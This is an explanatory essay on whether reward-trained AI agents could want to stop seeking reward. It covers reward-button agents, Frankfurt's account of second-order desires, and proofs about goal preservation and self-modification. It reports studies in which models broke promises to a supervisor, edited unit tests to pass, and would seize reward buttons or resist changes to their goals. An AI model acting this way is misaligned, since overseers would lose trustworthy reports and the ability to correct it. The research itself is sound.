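# Whether reward-trained agents develop preferences about their own reward-seeking

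## The question and the terms it needs

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a machine by scoring what it does. The score is a number called the reward, and training adjusts the machine to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers use the same mathematics to model how animals and people make decisions. A system that learns this way, called an "agent", may come to seek reward or whatever reliably brings it. Some people who seek a drug also want to stop wanting it. The question is whether an artificial agent could take a similar attitude to its own reward-seeking.

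Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of future AI that would learn roughly as the brain does, describes a concrete setup in *Reward button alignment*. Programmers connect an agent's reward to a physical button on a wall, and someone presses it a few times while the agent watches over a video feed. Byrnes argues that from then on the agent wants that person to press it again, much as a person or an animal wants more of an addictive drug after a few doses. Telling the agent about the button would not create this desire, since people get hooked by taking drugs, not by learning that drugs exist. The agent should already understand the world fairly well before the first press, and any other source of reward, such as curiosity, should be much weaker than the button or switched off.

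An agent in this condition will work for button presses. In one of Byrnes's examples, the owner gives the agent an account containing $100,000 and promises to press the button if he can later withdraw $1 billion from it. He will wait a year before pressing so that he can check for law-breaking. Byrnes calls this a terrible plan because a capable enough agent would try to seize the button.

Would the agent accept a procedure that removed its desire for presses and left the rest of it unchanged? Byrnes's set-up does not include such an offer. A reader of the essay objected that human addicts often do want to stop wanting the drug, and Byrnes attributed this to competing drives that the button agent would lack. The question probably can't be answered until it is clear what kind of learner the agent is, and what "seeking reward" and "wanting to stop" mean for it.

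### Reward, policy and value

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats reward as a function R(x, u) of the environment's state, x, and the agent's action, u. The agent's policy is the learned rule that turns its observations into actions. The textbook also says that the reward signal defines the agent's goal. That is a reasonable description of the problem the designers set, but it leaves open what the agent wants after training. Researchers dispute whether training produces reward-seekers at all.

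Reward measures how well things are going at this moment. The value function is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward a situation or plan will lead to over time. In the usual notation, the value of a situation s is the expected sum

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Booking a table at a good restaurant brings no reward by itself, yet it has a high value, because a good meal tends to follow.

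Agents commonly learn such estimates by temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate in the light of what happened next:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the situation that followed, and the bracket holds the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it got. The step size α sets how much of the gap the agent closes each time. Suppose pressing the button gives a reward of 1, α is one half, and we ignore the discount γ. The sight of a hand moving towards the button starts with a value of 0, then rises to 0.5 after one press, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. Value also spreads backwards to whatever leads up to the press. The situation just before the hand moves, say the agent's report that the job is done, reaches 0.25 after the second press and 0.5 after the third, because a valuable sight now follows it.

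Some methods do not use a value function. *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) describes policy-gradient methods as estimating from experience which small change to the policy's parameters would raise the expected reward, then making that change. In REINFORCE, a simple method of this kind, the agent acts and receives rewards, and the algorithm shifts the probabilities of the actions taken according to the total reward. The agent does not need to predict reward or have any concept of it. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classes actor-critic methods as a hybrid, because they pair a policy (the actor) with a learned estimate of value (the critic) that guides the policy's updates.

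Model-free methods learn by trial and error alone, while model-based methods also use a model of how the environment responds to actions. Byrnes has in mind an actor-critic agent with a learned model. The agent considers a plan, uses the model to predict the outcome, and uses the value function to judge that outcome. After the agent acts, temporal-difference learning moves the value function closer to the reward it received. This is why Byrnes thinks a few presses would be enough. AlphaZero, the game-playing program, needed millions of rewards to become good at Go, but a person who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can make a skilful plan to return.

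A planning agent can respond to the offer by predicting what its life would be like after the procedure and judging that future with its current value function. A simple policy treats the offer like any other observation and produces whatever response its training made likely. It might say yes without estimating what life without the desire would be like. In a related example from Byrnes, a person going upstairs to fetch a sweater knows that the climb is only a means of getting it. He thinks at least some model-based agents would have explicit knowledge of this kind, but agents that learn by model-free methods such as PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, probably would not.

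These labels describe a training algorithm, not everything a large network might learn to do. A language model learns a great deal about the world from text before it receives any reward, and it may do something like planning inside its policy even if the algorithm has no separate planner. Its reward usually comes from a grader, which is the person, program or model that scores its output. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, the grader is a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

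### What "reward-seeking" can mean

People use the phrase for at least four different things.

1. Repeating what earned reward before. An agent puts rubbish in the bin because training strengthened that behaviour. It need have no belief about reward.
2. Wanting the event that brings reward. The agent wants someone to press the button. Byrnes is firm that this differs from wanting reward, just as wanting to eat when hungry differs from wanting the signal that eating sets off in the brain.
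3. Wanting the grader's approval. The agent aims at whatever the grader will score highly. Byrnes expects some training schemes to teach an agent to value "seeming to complete the task", and to avoid getting caught misbehaving where its designers hoped it would avoid misbehaving.
4. Wanting the reward signal itself. The agent cares about the number, and would write a high one straight into its own reward channel if it could, which the field calls wireheading. Byrnes thinks the button agent would probably not want this, though he does not rule it out.

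These can all produce the same behavior during training, but their effects differ when somebody changes the arrangements. Suppose the programmers disconnect the button and tell the agent so. An agent that wanted the signal loses interest in the button at once, while one that wanted the press may keep asking for presses until further learning weakens that desire. If the programmers instead announce that nobody will ever look at a certain piece of work, an agent that wanted approval has lost its reason to do the work well, while one that simply repeats what earned reward carries on as before.

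The training set-up affects which of these an agent learns. In a variant that Byrnes also describes, the agent never sees a button. After it sends an email, the staff pause it, read the email, choose a score, and restart it with the reward arriving at once. From the agent's side, the reward comes right after sending the email, with no visible button press to start wanting. Byrnes expects that sending a good email would just feel satisfying.

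Strictly, reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what will earn reward, which excludes merely repeating behavior that was rewarded before. This looser sense still belongs on the list because people often confuse the two, and because an agent that only repeats rewarded behavior may have nothing to object to except a habit. If the agent does have a desire, what stopping would involve depends on what the desire is for. Someone who dislikes their eagerness to please an examiner has a different complaint from someone who dislikes a craving, and would want a different remedy.

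### Frankfurt's three addicts

The usual vocabulary for wants about wants comes from philosophy. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) argued that the structure of their will separates persons from other creatures that have desires and make choices.

For Frankfurt, a first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have or not to have a certain desire. An agent's will is the desire that moves it to act, or would if it acted. Someone who wants a particular desire to be their will has a second-order volition.

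Frankfurt's example of a physician shows that a person can have a second-order desire without a second-order volition. The physician treats narcotics addicts and believes he would help them more if he knew what their craving was like, so he wants to feel a desire for the drug. He may have no wish for the drug, and he does not want the desire to move him to take it, so he lacks the second-order volition. The phrase "second-order preference" conveniently covers both cases, since it includes any preference about which desires one has or acts on.

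Frankfurt then compares three addicts who have the same physical addiction and who all end up taking the drug. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and struggles against it, but always gives in. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. The wanton addict may feel the same conflicting desires, but he has no preference about which of them wins. Frankfurt does not call him neutral, because that would suggest he had considered both desires and found them equally acceptable. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, and if his desire for the drug began to fade, he would take steps to renew it.

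All three figures have counterparts in the button agent, but the wanton needs the most care because it can resemble an unwilling addict. Frankfurt says explicitly that a wanton may reason and deliberate at a high level about how to get what he wants, but he never considers whether his desires are desirable. A wanton can also have conflicting desires. Suppose the button agent also has a second drive, such as curiosity, and sometimes leaves the button to explore. Its desires now conflict, and it sometimes acts against its desire for the button, but this doesn't show that it cares which desire moves it. So neither intelligence nor inner conflict is enough to make an agent an unwilling addict.

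A second-order volition need not express a moral judgement. Frankfurt places no essential restriction on its basis and allows that a person may form one capriciously. An agent would have a second-order volition even if it wanted to lose its desire for presses only because that desire kept interfering with its exploring.

Frankfurt classed all non-human animals and very young children as wantons, and he thought that, among the creatures we know, only humans reflectively evaluate their own desires. But he thought it conceptually possible for members of some new species to be persons, and his definitions depend on how a creature's desires are organised, whatever it is made of. Other philosophers have objected to parts of the account, but its distinctions are useful even to someone who rejects his theory of free will.

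### What "wanting to stop" can mean

The mildest case is an agent that says it disapproves of its reward-seeking. Such statements are weak evidence even when people make them. An agent that wants a grader's approval also has a reward-seeking reason to disown reward-seeking if the grader likes to hear it, so an observer can't tell from the statement alone whether it is true or is itself an instance of reward-seeking.

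An agent might also want not to desire reward, even if it never says so. This is a second-order desire in Frankfurt's sense, and the agent may never act on it, just as many smokers would prefer not to want cigarettes but do nothing about it for years. Such a desire might show in how the agent ranks possible future versions of itself, if someone asked for the ranking and had reason to trust it.

Or the agent might act to block the desire, for example by asking the staff to lock the button in a room and give the key to someone who will refuse to hand it back. This is precommitment, which means removing an option now because one expects to choose it later. The desire remains but can no longer lead to a press. An agent can block a desire without wishing it away. Frankfurt's physician, for instance, welcomes the craving and may sensibly arrange things beforehand so that he cannot satisfy it.

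Finally, the agent might accept a procedure that removes the desire. Addicts are rarely offered one, but for software it could be an edit to the value function or further training. Acceptance would be stronger evidence that the agent wants to lose the desire than a statement of disapproval would be. But the agent might also accept because it expects something else it wants in return, or because training has taught it to agree to whatever its operators propose. An experimenter would have to vary the wording of the offer and what the agent gets in return, and see whether it still accepts. Refusals and failures also need careful interpretation. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to be rid of his desire but never is, so an agent's failure to remove a desire is evidence against its wanting to do so only if it was able to.

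The question can be studied without assuming that the agent is conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates desire with tendencies to act, feel and think in certain ways, and an observer can study how a machine acts and reasons without a view on whether it feels anything. Frankfurt allows that a person may want something without feeling any sensation at the prospect, and even without being aware of wanting it. A second-order preference does require the agent to represent its own desires somehow, so that its choices can respond to them. Frankfurt writes of a person becoming critically aware of his own will, which could mean felt awareness or only information that the agent can use. Byrnes expects brain-like AI to have a fairly clear claim to consciousness, and worries that getting it hooked on a button would be mean. If he is right, it matters morally whether the agent would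 take the offer. Finding out whether it would is a separate task, which can begin with observing what the agent does.

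## What an agent trained by reward comes to want

An agent can want to stop seeking reward only if it already seeks reward. Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning generally won't produce a reward-seeking agent, even though training pushes towards higher scores. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. A cleaning robot that was a reward optimizer would leave the trash on the floor if it got the reward anyway.

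### Reward as a multiplier

His argument is easiest to see in the update that REINFORCE makes after each action:

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. The last term is the change in the parameters that would make the action just taken more likely. G is the total reward that followed, and α is the step size. So the reward sets how far the parameters move. The policy takes in s and outputs a, so it never observes the reward unless the designers include it in s.

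Suppose a robot can bin a piece of trash or leave it, and its policy has a single parameter, θ, which sets the probability of binning to 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 the probability is 0.5. If the robot bins the trash and gets a reward of 1, then with a learning rate of α = 1, θ rises to 0.5 and the probability to about 0.62. A second reward of 1 raises the probability to about 0.71. A first reward of 2 would have doubled the first change in θ. Training has made the robot more likely to bin trash, though its one-parameter policy contains no representation of reward.

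A large network could have such an idea, and Turner's own trash robot is an example. A person presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. While it works, the robot's network is presumably processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the training strengthens whatever dispositions got the trash into the can. Suppose the robot later works out that the button causes these updates. Turner suggests dropping the word "reward", with its hint of pleasure, and calling it a "cognition-updater" instead. Pressing the button would make the robot more inclined to press the button. Why would it want that? Nothing in its training has strengthened thoughts about getting updates. (Turner adds that it might even avoid the button, to protect its concern for trash.)

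Turner describes a way for reward-seeking to develop. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward strengthens that thought along with the others that led to the meal, and over time the person acts more often for the sake of reward. Training can strengthen thoughts about reward only if the agent already has them and they influence what it does. Turner expects generally intelligent agents to care about reward to some extent, as a weaker motive that forms after others. He also thinks most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza and feel no pleasure.

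One objection is that some algorithms are proven to find the policy with the highest reward. Turner replies that if such a guarantee applied to people, they would have to become drug addicts. If taking cocaine on the other side of the world brought an enormous reward, the algorithm would pass that value back, step by step, until the learner set off to get it. The proofs require the learner to explore far more thoroughly than any real agent could, and an agent that tried every action once would soon destroy itself. The REINFORCE update has the same limitation, because reward can't strengthen button-pressing in a robot that has never pressed its own reward button.

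Training that selects agents for high reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, so the agents it produces may not want reward itself. If an agent is rewarded only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, and the animals mostly ended up wanting other things. This is a good reason to doubt that reward-seeking follows from the definition of the training. It is a weaker reason to think reward-seeking is rare, because if two motives earn the same score, selection by score gives no reason to expect one over the other.

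### Algorithms that do aim at reward

Turner did not make clear in the original essay which algorithms it covered, and the pseudonymous essayist Gwern objected that many algorithms obviously do optimize reward. A tree search, for example, looks ahead through possible moves, calculates the reward at the end of each line of play, and picks the move that leads to the most reward. Turner agreed about such cases, and on 18 September 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE.

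Gwern and Turner continued to disagree about AlphaZero, which combines a search with a network's learned estimate of how good a position is. Gwern sees the network as only a store of earlier results that shortens the search, and argues that with enough time the search will correct the network's mistakes and converge on the real reward. Programs of this type give up territory or pieces when they are ahead, because they are rewarded for winning regardless of margin. Turner answers that when the system relies mostly on the learned estimate, it may be aiming at things that used to accompany reward. Both may be right, Gwern about systems that search a lot and Turner about systems that search little.

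Gwern also doubts that the argument holds even when it is limited to model-free methods, because a model-free algorithm can train a network that itself learns from reward. If only the left of two levers gives a reward, a simple network trained by REINFORCE learns to pull that one. If someone then swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling the left one until much more training undoes the habit. But a network that has a memory and a running record of its own rewards, and has been trained through many swaps, pulls the wrong lever only a few times after a new swap, perhaps five, and then switches without any change to its parameters. Reward was only a multiplier for the simple network, but this one can also observe it and act on it. That doesn't yet make it a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, since nobody has offered it a way to get the reward without pulling the lever. But it does show that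 we can't tell what a trained agent is after just from knowing which algorithm trained it.

Language models complicate the original argument. Developers often train them with policy-gradient methods, but by then the models have already read about rewards, tests and graders, so they may start with the thoughts that the trash robot lacked. Turner wrote in his essay that he had not yet analysed what this early training on text would change. In 2025 he accepted that reinforcement learning could strengthen a language model's existing thoughts about reward, and he said he considered reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022. He still did not expect it to arise spontaneously from ordinary training.

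### A planner that wants the button pressed

Byrnes's button agent learns instead by updating an estimate, V, of the value of seeing the button pressed. Each press moves V towards the reward, r, by the rule V ← V + α(r − V). As in the earlier example, three presses with α = 0.5 and r = 1 take V from 0 to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875.

In REINFORCE the reward scales a change to behavior, whereas here it is the target that an estimate moves towards. After three presses, the agent assigns a high value to an event it can recognise and imagine. A planner can use that value to judge actions it has never taken. Suppose the agent notices a loose wire and predicts that mending it will lead to a press nine times in ten. It values the plan at about 0.79, although nobody has ever rewarded it for mending wires. Turner's robot would probably have to mend a wire by chance before it could learn to do so.

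The agent comes to value the button press because it sees the press just before every reward. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes calls this an easy case of a problem that is usually hard. He would be much less confident of getting an agent to want something abstract, such as being helpful.

This also explains why wanting the button pressed differs from wanting reward. The value function rates situations in the agent's model of the world, such as a hand on a button. The reward is a number that the learning rule uses to correct those ratings, and the agent need not have any concept of it. Byrnes wondered whether he had caused confusion by calling it a "reward button" when "big red button" would have done as well.

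Reward still shapes the desire. A reader suggested that the agent might generalise oddly, and Byrnes imagined one that also wants other red buttons pressed. If it first gives these the same value of 0.875, one press without a reward cuts that to about 0.44, and a second to 0.22. He expects the agent to be disappointed and quickly learn to want only the real button pressed. So an agent that keeps learning may come to act very much like one that wants reward, at least where it can try things and be corrected. But it chooses using its current values, and the correction comes afterwards. Byrnes thinks this matters for irreversible steps such as self-modification, and for things an agent deliberately avoids, as people avoid addictive drugs. Accepting an offer to remove the desire for presses would be an irreversible step of this kind.

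When another reader asked Byrnes how his account fitted with Turner's, he replied that he thought both were correct, partly because Turner was mostly thinking of model-free training while Byrnes has planners in mind, and partly because they make different claims. Turner denies that every agent will inevitably want the button pressed. Byrnes claims that designers can make such an agent by following his instructions if they want one, and he also describes how to avoid making one by hiding the scoring from the agent. The trash robot puts trash away because it has come to care about doing so, whereas the button agent would do it if someone promised it a press, and would gladly skip the work.

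### Measuring reward-seeking in language models

Neither argument shows what present-day language models do. The most direct test so far is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI models. The test is designed to measure how far a model seeks reward in the strict sense, which means having some idea of its grader and letting beliefs about what will score well guide its actions. Graders include both the scorers used in training and testing and the monitors that watch a model in use. The definition excludes, for example, a program that learned to circle endlessly in a boat-racing game, hitting targets for points instead of finishing the race. The paper also treats reward-seeking as something a model may do on one kind of task and not on another.

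A model trying to please its grader behaves the same as a model trying to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader and checked whether its behavior changed. Stating the new belief in the prompt was risky because models sometimes recognised the test and answered accordingly, and one treated the grader's stated preference as a trap. The researchers instead trained the models further on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers written as if the belief were true. These documents described what the grader and other parties wanted but never how an AI model responded, so that the model could not simply copy the behavior.

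A single false belief turned out not to be enough. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain coding style. It reasoned that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. So the researchers made two copies of each model and gave each copy a pair of opposed beliefs. One copy learned that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other learned the reverse. Then they compared how often each copy wrote comprehensions:

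gap = rate when the grader prefers them − rate when the users prefer them

If the first copy used comprehensions 90% of the time and the second 30%, the gap would be 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be zero for a model that ignored both parties and negative for one that sided with users.

To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, and the original model did already lean towards the grader. Still, it seems safer to trust changes between versions of a model than the size of any one gap.

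The researchers then examined four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that was designed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader against users, leadership or EU law grew from early to late checkpoints. Its choices in conflicts that did not involve the grader changed comparatively little, so it had not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. The growth was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises. It was smaller on moral dilemmas and a set of longer programming exercises, where it was uncertain or absent for some pairs of parties. The researchers don't know why, though the model may have recalled the invented documents less often on those tasks.

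Disagreements about coding style are harmless, so they repeated the comparison with honesty. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while the leadership demands honesty, and the other learned the opposite. Each copy then got a programming task it could finish only with a restricted tool. To get the necessary rights, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

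| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards lying changed its behavior little. The rate fell when the model believed that the grader rewards honesty. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate well below its starting level, probably because all of them discuss honesty a great deal. Late in training, then, the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

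In one transcript, chosen as a vivid example, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasons that the grader will run the unit tests, makes the promise and breaks it. In this case at least, the model considered both parties' wishes and chose which to follow.

The final comparison involved models trained to hack their rewards. Reward hacking is easy to confuse with reward-seeking, and the term is ambiguous. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) distinguishes training that reinforces unwanted behavior because it scores well from a model's cheating on a task it has been given. A model could do either out of habit, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without any belief about a grader. Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, had trained two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on programming tasks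 scored by unit tests, and both had learned to edit the tests. If they had learned only a narrow trick, new beliefs about which loops the grader preferred should have affected them no more than the original models.

On the short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that hacked. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Because the documents never mentioned editing tests, Højmark and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to satisfy the grader. Kimi's smaller increase fits Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the training less. The documents were also about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which are less relevant to a model from another company.

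These results come from o3 checkpoints that differ from the model OpenAI released, all from one run of one model family, and most of the tasks were short. The method is valid only if training on the documents changed the intended beliefs and nothing else that mattered, which the researchers checked only in part. They also needed many attempts to get the documents to work reliably, so if another model showed no gap, it would be hard to know whether the model was indifferent to its grader or the documents had failed.

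The models followed the grader's preference, but nobody offered them a reward signal in place of the task, so the results don't refute Turner's claim about reward optimizers. The results do suggest that the trash robot is a poor guide to a language model late in reinforcement learning, at least on some programming tasks.

The definition also leaves open why a model follows its grader. It may value approval for its own sake, or it may seek approval to protect something else, such as its chance of avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure does not distinguish these motives. The difference matters a great deal for an agent's attitude to its own reward-seeking. An agent that seeks approval only as a means could lose interest in it without regret once the grader no longer had power over what the agent cared about, whereas an agent that values approval for its own sake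 would be giving up something it wants.

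## Why an agent usually endorses what it already wants

Suppose an agent values button presses for their own sake, and somebody offers to remove that desire. According to an argument that is nearly twenty years old, the agent should refuse. It still wants button presses when it considers the offer, and without the desire it would stop working for them, so there would be fewer.

### Wanting as a means of getting

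The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification. A utility function scores how desirable possible outcomes are, and a planner uses those scores to choose between plans, much as the button agent uses its learned values. (By "drives" Omohundro meant tendencies that will be present unless someone counteracts them, not urges like hunger.) In a March 2008 talk, whose transcript he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of an agent that loves books but might acquire the goal of burning them, through a mutation or an arsonist's suggestion. It would then work against everything it used to want, so while it still loves books, it has a reason to prevent the change.

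Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, used the term "goal-content integrity" for an agent's tendency to protect its current goals from change. He limited it to final goals, meaning things an agent wants for their own sake. Agents drop and replace subgoals all the time as they learn, so the argument doesn't cover an agent that wants the grader's approval only as a means to something else.

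Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, applied the argument to an agent's preferences about its own desires. The main effect of wanting X is getting X, so if getting X seems good to an agent, wanting X will seem good too, without any special faculty of self-approval. The button agent values mending a loose wire because that leads to presses, and it can value its own desire for presses for the same reason. An AI that wants to cure cancer also wants to keep wanting this until cancer is cured. Byrnes thinks a standard utility-maximizer's preferences about its desires come only from this kind of reasoning.

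If he is right, the button agent would behave like Frankfurt's willing addict, though it may value its desire only for its usefulness, as a driver values a full tank of petrol. Even a purely practical preference like this counts as a second-order volition.

Byrnes lists three ways an agent's desire can have effects. The agent may act on it. Other people may be able to detect it and treat the agent differently, for example by locking the button away when they see how much the agent wants it. Or the agent's reward may depend directly on its thoughts, as it would if programmers wrote a reward function that subtracts points whenever the agent thinks about the button. Each of these effects can make the desire look good or bad to the agent. Byrnes expects only the effects of the agent's actions to matter in most future AI, though he believes that reward based on thoughts explains most of what people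 feel about their own desires.

### Why deleting a desire doesn't pay

An agent usually wants several things, and pursuing presses takes time away from the others. But if the desire for presses matters only through the acts it causes, there is a short proof that the agent could not do better overall by dropping it.

Let the agent have n desires, and let vᵢ(a) be how well plan a does by desire i. The agent's total evaluation of a plan is

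U(a) = v₁(a) + v₂(a) + … + vₙ(a)

and it chooses the plan with the highest total, a*. Now delete desire k. The agent will choose the plan that scores highest on U − vₖ, which we can call b. But b was available before the deletion, and a* had the highest total of all the available plans. Therefore

U(b) ≤ U(a*)

So the agent can't gain by deleting the desire, as judged by the evaluation it has when it decides. At best it does equally well, if b ties with a*. The proof works for any number of desires, whichever one the agent deletes. It also works if the agent deletes several or changes their weights, since it would still be choosing from the same plans.

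Here is an example with invented scores for an agent that wants both presses and exploration.

| Plan | Presses | Exploring | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work all day | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Divide the day | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Explore all day | 1 | 9 | 10 |

With both desires, the agent divides its day between exploring and working, and scores 11. If it deleted the desire for presses, it would explore all day, which it currently rates at 10. If it deleted the desire to explore, it would work all day, which it currently rates at 9. Deleting the desire for presses would raise its exploring score from 5 to 9, but the agent also cares about presses, and it would lose more from having fewer of them than it would gain from exploring.

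Byrnes considers whether one desire could win a "total victory" by erasing another. He tentatively thinks this is unlikely, and gives the example of an agent with a logarithmic utility function, for which each extra bit of X or Y matters less than the one before. Suppose such an agent has ten hours to divide between X and Y, and its utility is log x + log y, where x and y are the hours it spends on each. It does best by spending five hours on each. If it stopped wanting Y, it would spend all ten on X, which is the worst possible choice under its present utility function because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

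Bostrom mentions a similar result about information in a footnote. In formal models, knowing more never makes an agent worse off, provided the agent doesn't care about knowledge or ignorance for its own sake and other agents can't see what it knows. The deletion proof has similar conditions. The agent must have the same plans available with and without the desire, and a plan's outcome must not depend on whether the agent has the desire while carrying it out. The agent must also choose the plan it rates highest overall, which someone who gives in to a craving may fail to do.

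In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject the general claim that rational agents tend to preserve their goals. They take instrumental rationality to be about choosing suitable means to the ends one has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so they conclude that an agent can drop a goal without making any mistake about means and ends.

This objection seems right about what counts as a mistake, but it matters less for predicting what the button agent would do. The agent considers the offer while it still wants presses, and its planner picks whichever future it currently rates higher, so the agent will refuse whether or not accepting would have been irrational. The objection does show that the refusal depends on the planner being built to judge the future by the agent's present desires.

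### Which agents keep their utility functions

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out what happens when agents judge the future in other ways. In its model, with every action the agent both does something in the world and chooses the utility function or policy it will have at the next step. It can make any change at any time. In one example, an agent plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and gets a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

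A hedonistic agent scores each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. This agent types the command that changes its utility function, because every step from then on scores 1. Its total is then 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This is the highest total possible, and it equals 10 when γ is 0.9. The agent no longer cares whether it wins at chess, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores.

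An ignorant agent uses its current utility function but predicts the future as if it would always choose the way it does now. Changing itself makes no difference to its calculations, so it is indifferent to doing so and may damage itself by accident.

A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it correctly predicts how it would behave after the change. It can see that a version of itself satisfied with everything would have no reason to play well. Suppose good play earns 0.6 per step on average and careless play earns 0.1. With γ at 0.9, the two futures are worth about 6 and 1, so the agent doesn't type the command. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing optimally, any policy it later switches to will do just as well by its original utility function. It may still make harmless changes, such as ones that help it run faster.

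The agent in the deletion proof is realistic, since it predicts that it would choose b and then judges b by its current evaluation. A hedonistic button agent would also refuse a plain deletion, at least in the example above, because it would score its future by exploring alone and get 9 when it could have had 11. But it would accept an edit that left it satisfied whatever happened. It would then stop working for presses, even though it had never objected to wanting them.

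The hedonistic agent would instead delete its desire if that desire only subtracted points, one deduction for every hour without a press, because deleting it would raise the agent's future score. This case goes beyond the model used by Everitt and colleagues, which keeps all utilities between 0 and 1. It is perhaps the closest that a simple agent of this kind comes to an addict who wants to be rid of a craving because it hurts. A realistic agent would still keep the desire, because it would count the presses it would miss as a loss.

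An agent that keeps its utility function may still tamper with its reward. The chess agent's original utility is the last reward it received. Everitt and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't stop a realistic version of this agent from altering the chess program to give reward when the agent isn't winning. Byrnes similarly argues that an agent that plans with a learned model has reason to preserve its desires, but not the reward function that produced them. If it wants the reward signal itself, it will try to keep that desire while rewriting the reward function to return infinity.

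Byrnes doesn't think an agent would learn to welcome changes to its reward function, even after many of them. The desires an agent has at a given time guide its plans at that time, and if those desires concern the future, it will want to protect them from the next change.

These results describe ideal reasoners. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, extended the approach to agents whose surroundings can alter them, and acknowledged that practical agents rarely reason perfectly. Small errors turn out to matter a good deal. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that don't always pick the best action but never miss it by more than a small amount, ε. After t steps in which such an agent could modify itself, the most it can have lost is

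min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The loss grows because the agent discounts the future. If a change will do harm only at a distant step, the harm looks tiny today, so a slightly careless agent may accept it. If ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the most an agent could score is 10, and the worst-case loss is about 0.1 at step 23, about 1 at step 45, and all 10 by step 67. Agents that choose perfectly but have slightly wrong goals or beliefs don't deteriorate this way, because they turn down any change that looks bad to them.

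Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases and that a real agent may do better. Even so, an agent could lose its desire for presses through a series of careless edits without ever wanting to lose it. So if a reward-seeker stopped seeking reward after gaining access to its own code, that alone wouldn't show that it had objected to its reward-seeking.

### Desires that get in their own way

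Someone who badly wants to fall asleep may lie awake because of that desire. Lying still in the dark works better for someone who doesn't care whether they sleep. The deletion proof requires that the outcome of an act not depend on whether the agent has the desire, and this case violates that condition. We therefore have to write the evaluation as U(a, D), where D is the set of desires the agent has while it acts. Losing a desire can then raise the score of a plan that was already available.

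Derek Parfit discussed aims of this kind in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He called a theory about what to aim at "indirectly individually self-defeating" if someone who tries to achieve the aims it sets will achieve them less well as a result. One of his examples is Kate, a writer who cares so much about the quality of her books that she works until she is exhausted and depressed. She would be happier if she worked less, but she would work less only if she cared less about her books. Her work would then bore her, and her life would go worse overall. So a person may have a better life if she isn't always guided by the aim of having one. Parfit didn't think this refuted the theory that people should aim at their own good, because someone who accepts the theory can try to acquire whatever motives would serve that aim best.

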